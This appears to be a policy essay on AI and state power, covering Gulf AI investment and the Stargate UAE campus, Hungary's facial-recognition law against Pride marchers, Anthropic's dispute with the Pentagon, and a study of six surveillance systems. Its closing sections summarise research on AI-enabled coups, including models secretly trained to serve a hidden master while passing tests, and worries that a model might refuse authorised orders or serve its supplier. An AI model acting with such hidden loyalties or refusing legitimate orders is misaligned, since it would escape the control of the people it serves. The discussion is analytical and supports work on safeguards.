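In July 2025, *Wired* published a leaked message in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. Amodei accepted that this would probably enrich dictators and wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without some of it.

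Amodei still opposed building large training clusters in the Gulf, because they would give autocrats control of part of the AI supply chain. He thought investors with only a financial stake would have no such control, though he conceded that the hope of further investment could give them some soft power. Anthropic then accepted investment from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund in its $13 billion round in September 2025, and from MGX in a larger round in February 2026.

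Investing in an AI company gives a Gulf state less control than hosting its hardware. A minority shareholder can't switch off a data centre or copy a model's weights, and loses money if the company does badly. But a laboratory that needs to raise money every year has a reason to avoid offending the funds it will ask next. There is no public evidence that a Gulf investor has changed a decision at Anthropic or OpenAI, although this kind of pressure would rarely leave public evidence.

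Investment may have more effect on the US government. EnterpriseAM describes the UAE as a big investor in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI while AI is holding up the American stock market, which gives the administration an incentive to keep chips flowing. There is also a possible conflict of interest. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family. The July rule then promised favourable review of MGX's applications, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify. This doesn't prove an exchange of favours, and BIS gave another reason for rewarding the UAE, its help in the war with Iran. But BIS didn't explain why MGX was the only company to receive this promise.

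### Leakage to China and domestic surveillance

Computing power leaked to China could help it far more than the same amount helps the United States. If Chinese laboratories secretly rented a tenth of the finished first phase, they would gain about 200,000 H100-equivalents, which is over 4 percent of the 4.6 million that the Institute for Progress estimates China can already use, while the loss would barely reduce the American total.

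Opponents also fear that Emirati security agencies will use the campus to watch residents. In December 2019 *The New York Times* reported that Emirati intelligence was using ToTok, a popular messaging app, to track users' conversations and movements, and corporate records linked the app to G42. ToTok's founders denied that it was a spying tool.

But surveillance of this kind needs surprisingly little computing. Suppose each of the UAE's roughly 11 million residents sends 100 messages a day, each 50 tokens long, and a model with 100 billion active parameters reads them all. Reading a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so:

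tokens per second = 11 million × 100 × 50 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 640,000

operations per second = 640,000 × 2 × 100 billion ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁷

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps a third of that in practice, so mass surveillance would need only about 400 of them, less than 0.2 percent of the computing capacity of the first two buildings. The UAE could have obtained that many chips without the Stargate campus, and its government agencies have been able to buy them without a licence since July. Refusing to build the campus would therefore not have prevented mass surveillance. The licence exemption deserves more criticism than the campus, because the published text doesn't exclude the police or intelligence services.

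A government also needs people who can make such systems work, and American companies might help with that too. *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, reports that OpenAI recently signed four agreements with Abu Dhabi entities, covering government, energy, investment and technology. It mentions training and productivity but no limits on use by the security services.

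### The war with Iran

The most direct damage so far has come from Iran. After American and Israeli air strikes in early 2026, it fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces published a video with a map of what they said was the Stargate site. Two people told Reuters that the location, near an air base that hosts American troops, was correct.

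Khazna says its own data centres kept running and that construction continued. Even so, the UAE is reconsidering the design. Reuters' sources expect the first phase to go ahead with extra protection and the rest to become a network of smaller sites, some of them underground, with air defences and duplicate power and cooling. These changes would make the computing harder to destroy but more expensive. Spreading out the sites would also make the campus less useful for training, because large training runs work best when the chips are close together. The later sites may therefore be better suited to running models than to developing new ones.

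The partnership has continued despite the war. The war helped to produce the July rule, and OpenAI reached new agreements in November. But in October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that data centres across the region could be targets if fighting resumed, so companies that put important work in Abu Dhabi will need spare capacity elsewhere.

### The size of the host's leverage

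Whether the UAE could use the campus to put pressure on the United States depends on how much computing would be lost if it closed the site. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, world capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. If that rate continues and the United States keeps the 72 percent share that it has had since 2022, the comparison looks like this:

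| Date | Stargate UAE | World total | Stargate UAE as a share of the world total | Stargate UAE relative to the American total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 0.25 million | 42 million | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| January 2028 | 2.0 million | 108 million | 1.9% | 2.6% |

Changing the growth rate does not change the result much. If world capacity only doubled in 2027, the share in January 2028 would be 2.4 percent. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, a single American Stargate site, in Shackelford County, Texas, should have 1.4 gigawatts of computing power, more than the whole first phase in Abu Dhabi. At the assumed growth rate, the world would take about a week to add as much computing as Stargate UAE contains.

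The full five-gigawatt campus would matter more, since with similar chips it would provide about 10 million H100-equivalents. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, gives the lowest recent forecast for the end of 2028, about 200 million chips worldwide. If those are H100-equivalents, the campus would have about 5 percent of the total, but there is little sign that the UAE could finish it by then.

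OpenAI has more to lose than the country does. Epoch estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had half of these and its computing grew as fast as the world total, Stargate UAE would provide about 5 percent of its computing at the end of 2026 and 15 percent in January 2028. OpenAI has probably grown faster, which would lower both figures. Still, losing a tenth of its computing overnight would slow its services and delay its research, and the loss would be hard to replace because other companies would already have bought most of the world's new chips.

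A one-gigawatt cluster could give the UAE real leverage over OpenAI, but not over American AI as a whole. If the UAE seized the cluster, it would keep chips that G42 probably owns anyway, but lose access to new chips, Nvidia's support and OpenAI's latest models. The most valuable thing it could take would be a copy of OpenAI's model weights, if the company stored them there without adequate protection. The cluster's small size relative to American AI also weakens the case for the campus, because a cluster that small can't do much to relieve an American shortage of electricity.

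### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's plans are as large as the UAE's but would leave American companies with less control. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns its AI company, Humain, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain. In November 2025, Humain got the same approval as G42, for up to 35,000 GB300 chips. It aims to have 6.6 gigawatts of computing and handle 7 percent of the world's AI work by 2030. Amazon will run the cloud in one Saudi project, worth over $5 billion. In another, Humain expects to own and operate everything with Nvidia's chips and software, so the Saudi government could decide who used the computing without seizing anything from an American operator. But the July rule doesn't cover Saudi Arabia, so BIS can still attach conditions to each licence for Humain's chips.

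## AI power under elected governments in Hungary and the United States

Elections let citizens remove a government that misuses AI, but a government can do a lot of harm before the next vote. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary and the Trump administration in the United States had both won elections that their opponents could contest. In 2025 Orbán's government authorised facial recognition against people at banned Pride marches, and voters removed his government a year later. In 2026 the Trump administration tried to cut Anthropic off from government business because the company would not drop two limits on how the military could use its models.

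### Hungary's ban on Pride marches

On 22 February 2025, Orbán spoke of banning Budapest's annual Pride march. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Legislative bullying of protesters* reports that members of the governing majority then introduced a bill on 17 March, parliament passed it within a day, and it took effect on 15 April. Parliament also amended the constitution to support the ban, and the government said the changes would protect children, according to CMS's *Hungary amends constitutional and statutory provisions on the right of assembly*.

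The bill amended three laws, as EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, explains:

- Under the assembly law, police could now ban gatherings that broke a 2021 prohibition on showing or promoting homosexuality to minors.
- Under the law on petty offences, anyone who took part in a banned gathering committed an offence.
- Under the facial recognition law, police could use the technology for every petty offence. Previously they could use it only for those punishable by detention.

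Pride participants risked fines of up to 200,000 forint (about €500), as Euronews (2025) reported, and organisers risked a year in prison. People had to pay their fines even while challenging them, according to 24.hu's *A Pride-ot betiltó jogszabályok visszavonását kérik Magyar Péter kormányától* (2026). The change to the facial recognition law also applied beyond Pride, to people who dropped litter or joined other banned demonstrations.

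### How police could identify a marcher

Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers called a template. It compares that template with others made from official photographs, such as identity card photos, and returns the closest matches. A 2015 law gave Hungary a national register for this purpose. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group, warned a UN expert that the police could collect and keep marchers' biometric data and identify people almost immediately.

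Without such software, police have to stop people and check their papers, which is hopeless in a very large crowd. With it, most of the work moves to an office. Suppose cameras captured 200,000 usable faces, and an official needed ten minutes to check each match and issue a fine:

200,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 33,000 hours

About 19 officials could do that in a year, and fines at the maximum rate would total 40 billion forint, or €100 million. This kind of facial recognition is years behind the frontier of AI, so a government doesn't need to lead in AI to use it.

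### The EU AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using "real-time" facial recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. Attending a banned march is not among the exceptions. The Act treats identification from recordings as "high-risk" but does not ban it outright, and the duties for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect when the march took place.

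The plan's legality therefore depended largely on how quickly the police ran their searches. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who monitors the Act, told Euronews that the Hungarian plan would break it. Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged* quotes a letter to the European Commission in which civil society groups made the same argument. A Commission spokesperson answered that legality would depend on whether the police used live or retrospective recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. Hungary's minister for EU affairs, János Bóka, denied that there was a Pride ban.

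The critics had a good case if the police planned to identify people within minutes, because the Act counts short delays as real time. But the ban would probably not have applied if the police had filmed the march in June and searched the register in July. Marchers could not know which method the police would use, and a fine that arrives a month later can deter people about as well as one issued on the spot. The Act's distinction between real-time and later identification therefore gives protesters rather little protection.

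### The march of June 2025

The courts did not protect the march. The Supreme Court quashed one police ban on 31 May, according to ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026). But Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Hungary 2025*, which covers the whole year, reports that the court upheld every ban that organisers challenged, so the effect of the May ruling evidently didn't last.

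Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, helped to organise the march anyway. Up to 200,000 people came, according to Modern Ghana's *LGBTQ rights in Hungary*, while the organisers estimated 350,000 to 400,000. Amnesty International reports record attendance and no police interference. In July the police announced that they would not fine participants, but Human Rights Watch notes that Karácsony, as an organiser, faced criminal charges in January 2026. It is not publicly known whether the police ever ran footage of the crowd through the facial recognition system.

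The threat of identification failed to keep people at home and may have brought some of them out. The software could presumably have identified many marchers, so the government probably held back because fining 200,000 people less than ten months before an election risked losing votes. In Uganda, where the president had much less to fear from voters, police said they had used facial recognition to help arrest hundreds of people after protests.

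### What survived the 2026 election

Péter Magyar's Tisza party won the April 2026 election with a two-thirds majority in parliament, enough to amend the constitution. That month, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 law violated EU law. The police allowed Budapest Pride that June, although the ban had not been repealed. The civil liberties lawyer Szabolcs Hegyi suspects that Orbán ordered the 2025 ban and that the police allowed the 2026 march because the government had changed (Czene 2026, *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*). If he is right, the 2026 march depended on the new government's goodwill.

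On 13 October Hungary's parliament voted 139 to 51 to lift the restrictions on showing sexual and gender diversity to minors, as Wells (2026) reports in *Hungary votes to scrap anti-LGBTQ+ restrictions introduced under Viktor Orbán*. Human Rights Watch's *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LBGT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026) had pointed out that the government's bill kept the Pride restrictions in the assembly law. In June, six civil society groups had asked for a return to the narrower facial recognition law, but there is no sign that parliament has agreed.

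The Pride ban may now be difficult to use, because it relied on content rules that parliament has just removed. The facial recognition power never relied on those rules, and it apparently remains in law even though the politicians who created it were voted out. A future government could use it against people at any banned demonstration without passing a new law.

### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

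In the United States the dispute was about limits a company had set on military use of its AI. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the terms. Military users had fewer restrictions than ordinary customers and could, for example, use Claude for offensive cyber operations. But they could not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without human control.

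The court found that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the military version of Claude and had no technical way to enforce the terms.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

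### The directive and the two court cases

On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk the same day and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. The government normally reserves this label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

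In early March the Pentagon made the designation formal under two different laws. Anthropic had to challenge them in two different courts, with opposite results:

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Early ruling | Blocked on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 (25 September) |

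Good Morning America's *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation for Anthropic* (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued her March injunction because the record suggested that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press. Her August ruling confirmed this and found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. Much of the evidence came from the government's own conduct. Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security days before he declared Anthropic a danger. The Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic afterwards, and eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

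The Washington court, however, refused in April to suspend the other designation because it did not want to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it upheld the designation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary.

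The two judges in the majority read the statute's words "otherwise manipulate" broadly, so that a supplier can be a risk because of what it does to a product, whatever its motive. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic argues that the majority's reading would presumptively reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. This worry seems fair because almost every software supplier controls what its product will do.

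For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while other federal agencies may use Anthropic's products. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic was still a supply chain risk.

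### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's case is about democratic control. Voters elect the president and Congress, Congress makes the laws, and courts interpret them, whereas a company's executives answer to its owners. If Anthropic may forbid a lawful use it thinks is wrong, another supplier could forbid one that most voters support, such as helping to defend an ally. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute writes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier reserving control over lawful uses of technology that military missions depend on.

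Commanders also have to know that a system will work when they need it. Michael says that many companies in the Pentagon's supply chain develop weapons, so they can't depend on a model whose terms rule out weapons development. The restriction he describes is wider than the two limits in the court's account. The Pentagon also denies wanting to do what Anthropic fears. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD.

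Anthropic accepts that the military, not a private company, makes military decisions. It gives separate reasons for each limit. It set the limit on weapons because it considers today's models too unreliable to kill people without supervision. A manufacturer that knows its product is unsafe for some purpose can reasonably refuse to sell it for that purpose.

Its reason for the limit on surveillance is that the law is out of date. Agencies can buy some kinds of personal data, such as phone location records, without a warrant. That mattered less when analysts could study only a few people at a time. A model could combine such records into profiles of almost everyone. Each step might be lawful because legislators never imagined the result, so a promise to obey the law is a weak safeguard against such profiling.

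If the Pentagon doesn't want to do either of these things, the limits would barely restrict it, though it could still object in principle to asking a supplier's permission. OpenAI's conduct makes this objection harder to assess. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in its July 2026 principles, says its Pentagon contracts also exclude mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons. If those terms are as strict as Anthropic's, the limits alone can't explain why only Anthropic is considered a security risk. Outsiders would need to see the full contracts to compare them.

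The argument for democratic control supports the Pentagon's right to stop buying Claude, which neither Anthropic nor Judge Lin disputed. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The argument is a much weaker justification for Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, under which an aircraft maker could not have used Claude even in its civilian work. This wider punishment should worry other companies. Anthropic, which went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, could afford two lawsuits, but a start-up facing the same threat would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

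But a liberal society can't rely on companies to protect it from its own government. Anthropic's managers could change their minds, or the Pentagon could find a supplier with fewer scruples.

### Disputes over the American ratings

The Anthropic case is also evidence about how well American checks on the executive are working, which V-Dem and Freedom House judge differently. In 2026, V-Dem stopped classifying the United States as a liberal democracy, while Freedom House still rated it Free.

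Some political scientists distrust expert ratings in general. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that experts may have become more pessimistic even where institutions have not worsened. Using measures that require less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, they found little evidence of a worldwide decline in democracy. V-Dem researchers replied that such measures miss subtler damage, such as pressure on courts and journalists.

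That exchange predates the American downgrade and concerned the whole world, so it doesn't refute the new score. But it does identify a weakness in the score, because elections in the United States are still competitive and V-Dem's experts thought much of the damage was to the limits on presidential power, which are hard to measure without judgement.

Court records allow only a partial check, since a single case can't settle a national score. The president and the defence secretary punished a critic without a hearing, conduct that V-Dem's liberal index should register. A judge blocked much of the punishment within a month, and other agencies may use Claude again, which fits Freedom House's milder view. The judges also didn't simply follow party lines. Trump had appointed both members of the majority in Washington, but a Republican president had also nominated the dissenter.

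### Six systems in six countries

Sania and colleagues studied six AI systems instead of whole countries. They followed each system through ten stages, from the idea through purchasing, design and testing to oversight and present use. They drew on audits, purchase notices, leaked material and news reports, mostly gathered in July and August 2025. At each stage they looked for features that could help a government coerce people, escape accountability, control information, act against opponents in advance or exclude minorities. They also looked for safeguards that existed only on paper.

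| System | Where | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety number-plate cameras | United States | Police gave vague reasons for searches, which made audits ineffective |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Operators had wide discretion over when to use them |
| SlimmeCheck, for detecting welfare fraud | Amsterdam | It was more likely to flag non-Dutch applicants wrongly |
| Lavender, for choosing military targets | Gaza, by Israel | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target |
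| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Simple rules decided whom to detain |
| Sfera, for paying metro fares by face | Moscow | It led to the detention of 141 people over protests by 2022 |

In both democracies and autocracies, governments pooled data that people had given for other purposes, laws exempted the police or left gaps, and staff ignored rules meant to restrain them. Surveillance did not require central control. Businesses and residents' associations own much of the data from Flock's cameras, and informal sharing has let federal agencies get around state privacy laws. Because so many parties are involved, it is hard to hold any one responsible.

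Sania and colleagues conclude that a country's type of government doesn't fully explain which systems have these features. Their evidence supports that, but it doesn't show that the type of government makes no difference to what happens to people. They chose systems already known for surveillance, prediction or control and looked only for harmful features, leaving protective ones for later research. They ignored scale, so a fraud check in one city counts the same as a platform that helped fill detention camps. They also studied only one system per country and used only public information in English, which is scarcest for the most secretive governments.

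The paper's cases suggest that checks matter. Amsterdam's officials dropped SlimmeCheck, the only system whose closure the paper could confirm, after audits found bias. But the American and British systems were still expanding, so democratic government does not guarantee this outcome. The paper advises developers to build safeguards into the technology because users often ignore rules. By that standard, Anthropic's limits were fragile even before the Pentagon rejected them, because they were contractual.

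### Davidson's argument about coups

In Hungary and the United States, people still had to carry out the government's orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, take the worry that AI could free a ruler from needing human enforcers and apply it to democracies.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could help someone seize power:

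- **Open loyalty.** A head of state insists that military and government AI systems obey him personally, and uses them to replace people who might resist.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at a developer trains a model to serve a hidden master. The model passes its tests, and the government later puts it into important systems.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group controls models far better than anyone else's and uses them to plan a takeover, break into networks or design weapons before others can respond.

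A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose a plot needs n people, each would refuse with probability r, and a single refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, then:

chance that nobody refuses = (1 − r)ⁿ

With r at 5 percent, a plot that needs 100 people has a 0.6 percent chance of going ahead. If AI reduces the number to 10, the chance rises to 60 percent. Real conspirators influence one another, and many coups have survived a few refusals, so the exact figures mean little. But the calculation shows that a society can lose much of its protection even when a plot still needs some people.

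Copies of an AI model do not decide independently, so if one obeys or refuses an illegal order, the others will probably do the same. How developers train the model, and who can change that training, could therefore matter more than the views of any individual officer.

The argument is a forecast, as no leader has yet seized power this way. It requires AI that can replace soldiers and officials, and armed forces that have actually replaced them with it. If Ding is right that militaries absorb new technology slowly, there may be decades to prepare. A would-be dictator's rivals would also have AI, unless one group was far ahead. Leaders can also weaken a democracy without a coup. Hungary's government gained its facial recognition power through a law passed by an elected parliament, so no soldier or machine had to break the law.

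### Checks that could stop a takeover

Davidson and colleagues propose different checks for the three dangers. To counter open loyalty, governments and developers would agree that official AI systems must follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and no official could change their instructions alone. To counter secret loyalty, independent experts would examine models for hidden aims, and armed forces would buy from several developers so that one corrupted model could not control everything. To counter exclusive access, developers would disclose what their best models can do and share those models more widely, including with the legislature and courts.

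The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause would do little to prevent a coup. It excludes using AI for one, but a president attempting a coup would insist that his orders were lawful, and someone would have to decide at once whether to obey. Judge Lin's first injunction took 27 days, and most coups are over much sooner, so any refusal would have to come from the people in charge of the AI system or from the system itself.

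Judge Katsas's concern becomes serious here because a model that judges the legality of its orders might refuse a valid one in battle, and a supplier that can train a model to refuse orders could also train it to serve the supplier. Narrow rules, such as refusing to help use force against Congress, would reduce the risk of wrongful refusals because the model wouldn't have to assess the legality of every air strike. Outside testing would reduce the risk of a model serving its supplier, though researchers can't yet reliably rule out hidden behaviour.

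Congress could write such rules into law. They would then have the backing of elected representatives, which the government says a company's terms lack. A law would also apply to every supplier, so the Pentagon could not avoid the limits by switching suppliers. OpenAI already says it supports legislation on the most dangerous military uses.
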